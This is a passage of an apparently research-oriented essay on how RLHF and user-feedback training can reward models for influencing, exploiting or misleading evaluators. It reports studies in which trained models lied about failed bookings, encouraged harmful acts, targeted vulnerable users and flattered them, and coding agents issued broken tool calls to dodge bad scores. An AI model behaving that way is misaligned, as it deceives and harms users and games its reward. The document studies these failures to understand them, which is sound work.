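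The top-right cell includes cases outside RLHF. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which people's features come from a fixed distribution but a prediction about a person affects that person's outcome. Its examples include the property company Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. Whether a model belongs in the bottom-right cell depends on the source of its reward. A chess-playing model changes the positions it will face, but the rules for winning stay fixed, so chess belongs in the bottom left.

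On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities on text that the student writes. Each token gets its own score, which depends on the text before it. The student's earlier tokens determine that text, but the teacher's probabilities for any given text don't depend on the student. A student could therefore lower its total loss by steering towards text on which it already agrees with the teacher.

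Whether training rewards this steering depends on which version of the gradient the developer uses. The usual token-level version credits each token only with its own agreement score. According to *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), this is equivalent on average to treating the texts the student produces as fixed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) calls this a semi-gradient because the calculation stops at the sampled text. This is another case where an incentive exists but the training rule doesn't reinforce it.

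The sequence-level gradient also counts a token's effect on later text, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains using the MiniLLM method as an example. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that this gradient favours tokens after which the student and teacher agree more closely. Suppose the teacher gives two opening tokens, A and B, equal probability. The student and teacher agree completely after A but differ by a KL divergence of 1 after B. The sequence-level gradient then trains the student's first token as if the teacher had given A a probability of 73% and B 27%.

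A student that steers in this way still doesn't change the teacher, so inputs that depend on the model's output are not sufficient for an incentive to influence the evaluator. They aren't necessary for an influence incentive either, since the charity forecast has one even though its inputs are fixed, because its target changes.

### The path through the evaluator's belief

A causal influence diagram can be used to check for such incentives without working out the numbers. It represents a decision problem as variables joined by arrows, each showing that one variable directly affects another. One variable is the agent's decision, at least one is its utility, and the arrows never form a loop.

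Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Informally, an agent has one on a variable $X$ if its decision affects its utility by way of $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there must be some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid c] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid c]$$

Here $c$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $U$ is its utility. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. In RLHF, this means a rater scores the actual response while holding the beliefs that a different response would have given them.

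Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. $X$ must therefore be both useful and possible to control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) explains why an earlier definition that required only usefulness was too broad. Under that definition, a chess program would have an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if no move could bring that about. The paper also describes a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision can affect the results through attendance, so the diagram allows a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on it.

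For a single RLHF rating, the relevant path is

$$\text{response} \longrightarrow \text{evaluator's belief} \longrightarrow \text{rating} \longrightarrow \text{reward}$$

The full diagram also has an arrow directly from the response to the rating, for features such as layout that affect the score without changing what the evaluator believes about the answer. The evaluator's belief lies on a path from the response (the decision) to the rating (the utility), so an instrumental control incentive on it is possible. The prompt can't be subject to one, because it has an arrow into the response but none back. The evaluator's mood that evening may depend on the response, but this rating doesn't depend on the mood, so a change in mood is a side effect, which the definition excludes.

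In the diagram for supervised learning, the prediction and the stored label both have arrows into the loss, but no arrow runs from the prediction to the label. In the charity example, the forecast affects the event it is scored against, which adds a path from forecast to event to loss. A stop-gradient leaves that path in the diagram but excludes it from the training update.

*MONA* applies the path criterion to short-sighted training, in which an agent takes several steps but learns from each one separately, with an overseer's approval as part of the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner can have a control incentive on the current state and reward and all later ones, whereas a MONA agent can't have one on the later ones. It can still have a control incentive on the current approval.

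Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering when the person makes the judgement. They liken standard RLHF to a "final reward" objective, in which the person evaluates the whole episode with the beliefs and preferences they have at its end. In their example, Bob dislikes the first conspiracy post, which initially lowers the reward for influencing him. If he rates that post only after it has changed him, this penalty disappears, and influencing him becomes the best policy even with a horizon of one step. They suggest that such influence in RLHF could take the form of flattery or hiding information.

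### Why a path is only a possibility

The diagram shows little about how strong the influence is, as two versions of the charity forecast illustrate. Suppose the forecast has less influence, so that $q = 0.35 + 0.3p$. The self-consistent forecast is still 0.5, but the expected loss is now $0.25 + 0.4(p-0.5)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. An extreme forecast would make the event somewhat more predictable, but not enough to offset the forecast's inaccuracy.

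In this weaker case there is no instrumental control incentive, although the arrows are the same. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who has chosen 0.5 gains nothing by controlling the event. With $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$, the incentive is large. A forecaster who has announced 1 has an expected loss of 0.10, but that loss would be 0.90 if the event's probability were 0.1, as it would be after a forecast of 0.

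The result in the weaker case depends on symmetry around one-half. If the slope stays at 0.3 but $q = 0.42 + 0.3p$, the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, while the best-scoring forecast is 0.675. With a forecast of 0.675, the event happens about 62% of the time, so even weak influence produces an error of about five percentage points.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that the user of a diagram must already know which variables affect which. In RLHF, the strength of the incentive to influence the evaluator depends partly on how easily a response can change the evaluator's beliefs and how much the rating depends on those beliefs. It also depends on the alternatives, since misleading the evaluator may add little to a policy's rating if the policy can easily find the right answer.

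An instrumental control incentive also doesn't show that a model intends to influence anyone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the two. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether control over a variable would affect an optimal policy's utility.

### Informing and misleading

A good answer can also earn its rating by changing what the evaluator believes. Suppose a rater believes that a piece of code is correct, and a response points out a bug and gives an input that triggers it. The rater runs the code, changes their mind and gives the response a high score. The response has changed the standard it is scored against, so the target depends on the output. A response that invents a bug has the same causal diagram. Removing every path through the rater's beliefs would therefore also remove the reward for teaching people things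 they didn't know.

Research on forecasting has the same ambiguity. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* gives an example in which predicting how severe an illness will be affects the patient's treatment, and so their chance of survival. A hospital would want such a prediction to change the outcome. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that designers may choose a loss to encourage favourable outcomes as well as accurate predictions.

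*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence someone's action in a way that leaves them worse off, and a cooperation incentive as an incentive to influence it in a way that leaves them better off. These definitions are for settings with several agents, but the idea also applies to RLHF. Applying the definitions requires a measure of the person's welfare that doesn't come from behaviour the agent may have influenced.

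Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition. They say an objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences or beliefs develop, compared with a system that does nothing. Useful teaching would often count. They agree that this influence can be desirable, and say it may be the main reason to build an educational assistant.

### Comparing a rating with an informed one

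A path through the evaluator's belief therefore needs a further test. One candidate is the gap between the rating that a response receives and the rating that the same evaluator would give it if they knew the relevant facts. Write the actual rating as $r(x,y)$ and the informed rating as $r^*(x,y)$. The gap is

$$g(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$$

A response that misleads evaluators earns a higher rating than they would give it with full knowledge, whereas one that informs them can earn a high rating with no such gap.

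Suppose a user asks for a repair to a program that fails on some inputs. These invented ratings show how the test works:

| Response | Actual rating | Informed rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working repair, with a test that demonstrates it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A partial repair, with a warning that two cases still fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same partial repair, with a claim that every case passes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

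The false claim leads the honest warning by 0.3. With the KL penalty's $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the earlier example, training to the optimum multiplies the false claim's odds over the warning by $e^3$, or about 20. If the ratings were informed, the warning would lead by 0.3 and gain the factor of 20 instead. If every response had the same gap of 0.6, the gaps would cancel in each comparison and have no effect. Training therefore rewards misleading the evaluator to the extent that a misleading response has a larger gap than its alternatives.

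The working repair still scores 0.1 higher than the false claim, so training favours it over the other two options if the policy can produce it. The false claim has an advantage when the policy can't do the task and must either admit this or hide it. In this example, the influence incentive is a problem mainly on tasks that are hard for the policy and whose results are hard for the evaluator to check.

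A gap alone doesn't prove influence. A rater may already believe, wrongly, that programs with more comments contain fewer bugs. A heavily commented response can then earn an inflated rating by exploiting that belief without changing it. The two cases can be distinguished by whether the error existed before the rater read the response. In the table, the response created the rater's false belief about the repair.

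The informed rating should come from an evaluator who knows the facts about the code but judges the response by what the user needed. Otherwise, an expert who already knows why a program fails may undervalue a clear explanation because it teaches them nothing. Thorough tests can supply most of the facts about a program, but for a medical or historical question, raters may need an expert or a reliable record. If the experts disagree, the gap is uncertain too.

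The ratings can't supply the missing information. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and chooses the behaviour without regard to what the person wants, then the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. Raters are not that easy to manipulate, but a rating of 0.8 still doesn't show whether the repair works or the rater merely believes it does.

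The test works less well when a response changes the evaluator's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one. He would rate this encouragement highly before his values changed and badly afterwards. He might know every relevant fact at both times, so more information would not determine which rating is correct. Carroll and colleagues call an objective that relies on one chosen set of preferences a "privileged reward", and argue that choosing the set is a normative decision that can't be derived from the mathematics.

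The paper proposes a cautious alternative that accepts influence only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer the system's behaviour to having no system. In Bob's case, doing nothing may be the only policy that meets this requirement, because one version of him wants conspiracy posts and the other doesn't. The informed-rating test is therefore most useful for questions of fact, such as whether a program works, where the evaluator's knowledge can change while their values stay the same.

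## Frozen reward models, retrained reward models and live users

In the program-repair example, a person read each response before rating it. During the reinforcement learning step of a standard RLHF run, a reward model scores each response, and it has no beliefs about the program that a response could change. So the way developers run the training loop determines whom a response can influence.

| Version of the loop | What an output can change before a later score | Does the bandit description hold? |
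|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Nothing | Yes |
| Offline DPO | Nothing, since training uses only stored choices | Training samples no new responses to score |
| Reward model retrained on new outputs | The next reward model, and often the next prompts | Within a round, but not across rounds |
| One rater who judges many items | Possibly the rater's mood or standards | Only if nothing carries over |
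| Conversation with a real or simulated user | The user's next message, actions and ratings | Only if training scores one reply at a time, with the history fixed |

### When nobody reads the response

Suppose developers collect comparisons in March, train a reward model in April and never update it. In May the policy writes a confident false claim and gets a high score. It seems wrong to call this influence, because no rater saw the claim. A frozen reward model also gives a response the same score whether or not it has just processed another one. In the causal diagram, the arrow runs directly from the response to the score, with no belief in between for the policy to control. This is more accurately called *exploitation*, because the policy earns reward from a fixed flaw in the reward model without changing it.

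A failed update at Meta shows that a policy can exploit a reward model without becoming more popular. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured each new version's win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred its answer over the old version's for the same prompt. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50–65% on user traffic. Version 12 reached 70.7%, but only 43.7% on internal testers' conversations, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in a seven-day trial. The policy had moved towards text that the reward model overrated, and Nie and colleagues now aim to keep win rates below 65%.

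### What the raters left behind

Not every flaw in a reward model is a failure to predict the raters. As before, let $r_\phi$ be the reward model's score for a response, $r$ the raters' actual rating and $r^*$ their informed rating. The excess in the score has two parts:

$$r_\phi - r^* = \underbrace{(r_\phi - r)}_{\text{reward model's error}} + \underbrace{(r - r^*)}_{\text{raters' error}}$$

Version 12's high score seems to have come from the first part. The second part is the gap between the ratings evaluators actually give and the ratings they would give if they were informed. A perfectly accurate reward model reproduces that gap in full.

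Suppose 100 raters compare the honest warning about a partial repair with the false claim that every case passes, and 60 of them believe the claim and choose it. A reward model that accurately predicts these choices scores the claim $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points, higher than the warning. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the claim's odds over the warning by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The false claim influenced raters in March, and the training in May makes such claims more common. After release, similar claims can mislead users as they misled the raters.

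Strictly speaking, freezing the reward model removes the influence incentive from that stage of training, because the policy can't raise its reward by changing an evaluator. But the policy still earns reward for behaviour that influences people, which matters more to someone assessing the released model.

Some models are trained on people's reactions at a much larger scale. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) filters 636 million logged reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform down to 435,000 samples, each with a history of 150 steps. A language model learns to predict from a user's history whether they will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next item. A policy trained against such a model could gain reward from whatever prompted those users to react, whether or not they would endorse it on reflection.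 Because the predictions depend on the history, the policy could also gain reward by showing an item that makes the simulated user more receptive to the next one.

### Stored comparisons and DPO

For each stored pair of responses, offline DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

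where $y_c$ is again the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $h_\theta(y)$ is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely. The policy can't influence anyone while this happens, because the raters have already made their choices. But if 60% of them chose the false claim, the loss is lowest when the claim's odds over the warning have risen by the same factor of 58. DPO therefore carries over the raters' error just as a frozen reward model does.

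It handles the reward model's error differently, since the policy never generates new text for a reward model to overrate. That doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Rafailov and colleagues in which related forms of over-optimisation arose without an explicit reward model.

If the stored responses came from the model that DPO is about to train, that model has already affected the comparisons. If developers also sample and label new responses after each update, they restore the feedback loop. Meta used this kind of online DPO before it switched to GRPO.

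### When outputs become the next training data

After each release, Meta collected conversations with the new version, had annotators compare responses, retrained its reward models and trained the next version. In round $k$, the prompts $D_k$ and the reward model $r_k$ are fixed, so the bandit description holds. Across rounds it fails:

$$\pi_k \longrightarrow (D_{k+1},\, r_{k+1}) \longrightarrow \pi_{k+1}$$

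The policy $\pi_k$ affects what users write next and which responses annotators compare, so it affects both the prompts and the reward model in the following round.

Both effects were large enough to matter in practice. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions. In a live trial, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement per active user. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61% of annotators' choices in live chats from its newest batch, but only 50–51% in each of the three later batches, which is close to chance.

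This doesn't mean the chatbot had changed the annotators' tastes. The conversations and responses had changed too, and a reward model trained on all the batches did about as well on the September choices (64%) as on the December ones (67%). If the annotators had reversed their preferences, one model could not easily have fit both.

A policy gradient in round $k$ credits a response only with its score from $r_k$. It doesn't reward the policy for making $r_{k+1}$ more lenient, so it doesn't expose the policy to any incentive to do that. To choose which version to keep, Meta randomly assigned users to the old or new version for a week and compared their engagement. This kind of outer loop can, by contrast, favour a model for its effect on later inputs.

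Meta's "engagement depth" averages use over only those people who used the chatbot at all during the week, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose half of 100 users chat for 10 hours and half for 2, an average of 6. If a new version drives away half of the light users, the average rises to 7.3 hours, although nobody chats for longer. Meta also measured "engagement breadth", based on how regularly people used the chatbot, which would fall in this example. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both measures, so the results give no sign that new versions drove light users away.

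Retraining can correct a reward model's old errors but may not correct influence that has already succeeded. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whose preferences have changed may express the new ones in the next round. For example, once a user has become a conspiracy theorist, new comparisons from him will favour conspiracy posts.

### A bias that comes with quality

Developers often use the model they are about to train to generate the responses that evaluators compare. The model's habits can therefore shape its own reward, even in the first round. In *Alignment Tampering* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested how large this effect can be.

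They planted the problem deliberately, using supervised training to teach the open model Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI". The other didn't mention AI but was unhelpful and told the user to do harmful things. After training, the model mentioned AI in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing "can you" and in 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

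Hahm and colleagues then ran the usual pipeline with GPT-4.1 in place of the raters. It ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst were paired as the chosen and rejected responses. Only the chosen response mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%.

When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings did the opposite, scoring the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. The rankings recorded which response was better but not why, so the reward model attributed part of the quality to the word.

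Training then amplified the bias. On a sample of ordinary prompts, the share of responses mentioning AI rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-N sampling raised it from 0.20 with one sample to 0.60 with 16. GPT-4.1 also rated the responses higher in quality, so a developer who monitored only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

To check that the result didn't depend on an AI judge, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 people through the survey platform Prolific. Each person picked the best and worst of four responses for each of 50 prompts, for 1,000 prompts in total. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 36.05% of cases, while only the less preferred response did in 1.31%.

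The trigger words weren't necessary either. Without them, a model that mentioned AI in 45.4% of its answers reached 97.2% under best-of-16. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. If a biased answer always beats an unbiased one, the selected answer is unbiased only when all $N$ samples are, so the bias rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.454)^N$$

This gives 70% for two samples and 91% for four. The observed rates were somewhat lower, at 65.0% and 81.6%, because the biased answer doesn't always win.

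Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and expressions of self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased answers only slightly better than the others, the rate of biased answers still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. It didn't rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

### Two routes to the same bias

One experiment complicates the idea that the model had tampered with its evaluator. Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-N sampling with four outside reward models, which had never seen the tampered data and preferred responses without "AI" when the content was similar. The bias rate still rose, because the model's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI and any competent evaluator would have selected them.

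To isolate the effect of the tampered comparisons, the researchers trained two other models that had no planted link between quality and the word. After PPO against reward models trained on the tampered data, the bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The altered reward model therefore has an effect of its own, but these increases are much smaller than in the main experiment. In a further best-of-N test, replacing as little as 5% of an ordinary dataset with biased comparisons amplified the bias.

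Hahm and colleagues tried several remedies, each with a trade-off in quality. When they repeated the cycle of labelling and retraining five times, the bias grew as before in the second and third rounds. By the fifth it grew much more slowly, but so did quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, limited the maximum bias rate under PPO to 0.59 and 0.67, but their policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, WARM, the win rate exceeded 90% but the bias rate was 1.00. A detection method based on clusters in the model's internal representations had a false positive rate of 56%.

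These experiments show that RLHF can amplify a bias when the biased answers are also the better ones. They don't show how often ordinary models have such a bias, which Hahm and colleagues call an open question. The planted contrast between biased and unbiased answers was also extreme, because the unbiased ones were written to be bad. The effect doesn't require an incentive to influence evaluators. The starting model received no reward for skewing the comparisons, and the human raters judged quality by the same standard throughout.

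### One rater and many responses

Raters usually judge many items in a sitting. If one response changes how a rater judges the next, the bandit description is inaccurate even when the list of prompts is fixed. For instance, a flattering answer might leave a rater in a generous mood. Psychologists also argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, so an early response might set the standard for later ones.

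Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out how a change in raters' state could reach the policy. Suppose a fraction $f$ of comparisons come from raters in an altered state, which raises their chance of choosing a certain type of response by $\delta$. The overall chance of choosing it goes from $p_0$ to

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.15, a 50-50 choice becomes 53-47. The reward model then scores that type of response 0.12 points higher, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies its odds by about 3.3. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

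The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative. It proposes that psychological strain at work, such as from hours of reading distressing material, might lead raters to favour immediate emotional validation. The evidence for such strain comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence from raters who rank responses. A model's own answers might also alter a rater's mood enough to affect later ratings, but this is a further conjecture.

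Even if a rater's mood carries over from one item to the next, standard RLHF would probably create only a weak incentive to influence it. A cheerful rater may like both responses more, but equal increases cancel in a Bradley–Terry comparison, so mood matters only when it changes which response wins. The reward model also scores each prompt and response without information about what the rater read before, so training doesn't reward a flattering answer for the good mood it left behind. Training on the sum of one person's successive ratings would remove that protection. Developers could measure the carry-over by randomly varying the first item a rater reads and comparing the ratings of an identical second item.

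### Why a conversation brings back state

In a conversation, carry-over is unavoidable, because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a recent way to train on such exchanges. The policy talks for several turns with a simulated user, which is itself a language model with frozen parameters, and GRPO learns from the rewards of complete conversations. The probability of a conversation is

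$$\rho(x)\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\, u(z_t \mid H_t, y_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ the policy's reply and $u$ the simulator's probability of answering with $z_t$. For a single response written token by token, the factor corresponding to $u$ was always one, so it dropped out. Here it depends on what the policy wrote.

*MIMESIS* excludes the simulated user's words from the policy's loss, but they stay in the conversation history given to the policy and can affect the outcome of the task. A reply that makes the simulated user more agreeable can therefore earn credit for something that happens two turns later. Freezing the simulator's parameters doesn't prevent this, because the simulated user's state is in the conversation text, which the policy helps to write.

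Developers can also train on conversations without giving the policy this option. Meta kept the conversation history fixed and optimised only the next reply, which made each update a bandit problem.

### Rewards that change with the person

The theory of influenceable reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues developed, covers settings like this. An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. Their dynamic reward MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states", which include a person's beliefs, preferences and emotions, and gives each state $\theta$ its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. Whoever sets the objective must then choose which state's reward function to use. Two of the options are

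$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the outside world, $a_t$ the action and $\theta_t$ the person's cognitive state at step $t$.

Summing the ratings a user gives after each turn corresponds to the real-time version. Carroll and colleagues prove that this version rewards influence over a long enough horizon under fairly simple conditions. They assume that the person has two cognitive states, that one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second, and that the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it. Influence then loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain recurs. If changing the person loses 100 points once and adds 5 points to every later turn, the gain makes up the loss after 20 turns.

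A frozen reward model fitted to one person's current views corresponds to the initial version. Changing the person's views doesn't change the scoring, but the model may still have an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of its user, Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. If he did change his mind, the chatbot could score higher by changing it back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

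### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests what a language model learns when the people it talks to also provide its reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

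They chose four settings in which they expected trouble, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user was already considering | The user wanted support for it |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme their view | The user liked agreement |
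| Booking help | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded | The user believed the claim |
| Advice about a risky act | Play down the dangers | The user went ahead, enjoyed it and rated later replies higher |

Therapy talk and political questions are mainly cases of exploitation, because the simulated users already liked agreement. The false booking is influence within a single rating, since the user can't see that the booking tool returned an error. Only the advice setting depends on a change that lasts from one turn to the next. In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The model encouraged it, and the patient skipped the dose and reported feeling "free and liberated".

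### Targeting a few users

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward it, and gave the model notes from earlier conversations that hinted at each user's character. Even when these vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and normally with the rest. In one test, two versions of a chef, Mateo, described the same outbursts of anger at work and at home. The model offered to help the "independent" Mateo explore the causes, but told the "gullible" one that his staff and family were weak and incompetent.

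Such a small share is enough because a policy in a contextual bandit can choose a different response for each context. If the context reveals that a user is vulnerable, the best response to that user doesn't depend on how many others are like them. A smaller share only leaves fewer examples to learn from. Targeting vulnerable users therefore doesn't require the policy to change its future inputs, so a strict contextual bandit can reward it.

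In runs where half the users were vulnerable, the model could identify them not only from the notes but also from arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or the user's reply in the second turn, although the two groups were sometimes harder to tell apart this way. Paid raters are harder to target. Unless they hold the conversations themselves, the model usually has no information about who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

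After Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by suggesting that a weekend of subtitled films would be tiring. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

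The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers' prompts determined which of them rewarded harmful replies. The results therefore provide little evidence of how common such users are, but they show that a model can learn through training to find them if they exist. The evidence about long conversations is weaker. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They suspect that their training method wasn't good enough at learning over many steps.

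### Training on real users

By 2026, some developers were frequently retraining models on data from live users. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described how it turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards and produces a new checkpoint of its coding agent about every five hours. Training on real users avoids the errors of a simulated user, but each checkpoint also affects the code and requests that the next one receives.

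According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's account, the updated agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often in live comparisons, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The training also taught some models to avoid bad scores by issuing broken tool calls, which escaped negative rewards, or by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits. Both are forms of exploitation. A needless question delays an edit that might earn a bad score, but it need not change what the user would think of that edit.

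Meta found that thumbs-up ratings had the opposite effect. Nie and colleagues observed that users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and saved their approval for the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare this problem with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. They concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, and used them only as additional scores when selecting examples for supervised training.

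## How rating-based training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing a false or unsound view that a user has stated or implied. It is the best-documented way that human ratings can make a language model less truthful. It can look like proof that models learn to manipulate their raters, but whether it is depends on how training turns a preference among raters into a habit in the model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes two steps. First, raters' comparisons give a higher reward to responses that agree with the user. Then optimisation makes high-reward responses more common. The second step is simpler and accounts for the size of the effect.

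### From a 62% preference to 76% agreement

Suppose a user suggests, wrongly, that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Before RLHF, the policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. Given one response of each kind, raters prefer the agreeing one about 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5, since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$.

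Shapira and colleagues use the same exponential reweighting of the old policy as before, but define $\beta$ the other way up, so each response's weight is $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Here a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure, and a KL penalty of 0.1 in the earlier examples corresponds to a $\beta$ of 10. In the muscle example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$:

| Pressure $\beta$ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement rate |
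|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

Raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every row. A policy that only reproduced their choices would agree 62% of the time, but RLHF maximises reward, so with enough optimisation pressure the policy agrees much more often than that.

### When optimisation increases a behaviour

The paper's first theorem covers any behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

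$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy (the one before RLHF), $\pi^*_\beta$ is the ideal trained policy, and $Z_\beta(x)$ is the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$. The proof is short. The trained policy's average of $g$ is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z_\beta(x)$, and subtracting the base policy's average of $g$ leaves the covariance. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the base policy's own responses, it tends to occur with a large $e^{\beta r}$.

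For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is the base rate $p$, times $1-p$, times the difference in average $e^{\beta r}$ between responses that show the behaviour and those that don't. In the example, with $\beta$ at 2 and the correcting response's reward set to zero, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2.72 - 1)$, or 0.36. Dividing by $Z$, which is 1.52, gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the base policy nearly always does the same thing. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, a $\beta$ of 4 would raise agreement to 7%, compared with 76% from a base rate of 30%.

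When optimization pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the theorem implies that agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

Strong pressure can reverse the effect on agreement, because exponential weights favour rare responses with very high scores. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth, an unusually clear one, scores 5, so corrections average 0.5. A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises agreement slightly, to 31%. A $\beta$ of 1 lowers it to 7%, because the clear corrections receive most of the weight. Conversely, a few exceptionally convincing false answers could make a policy sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

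Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule but uses the response's reward rank instead of the exponential. If every agreeing response in the muscle example outscores every correction, the agreement rate is $1 - 0.7^N$, as with the planted biases. With four samples, it reaches 76%.

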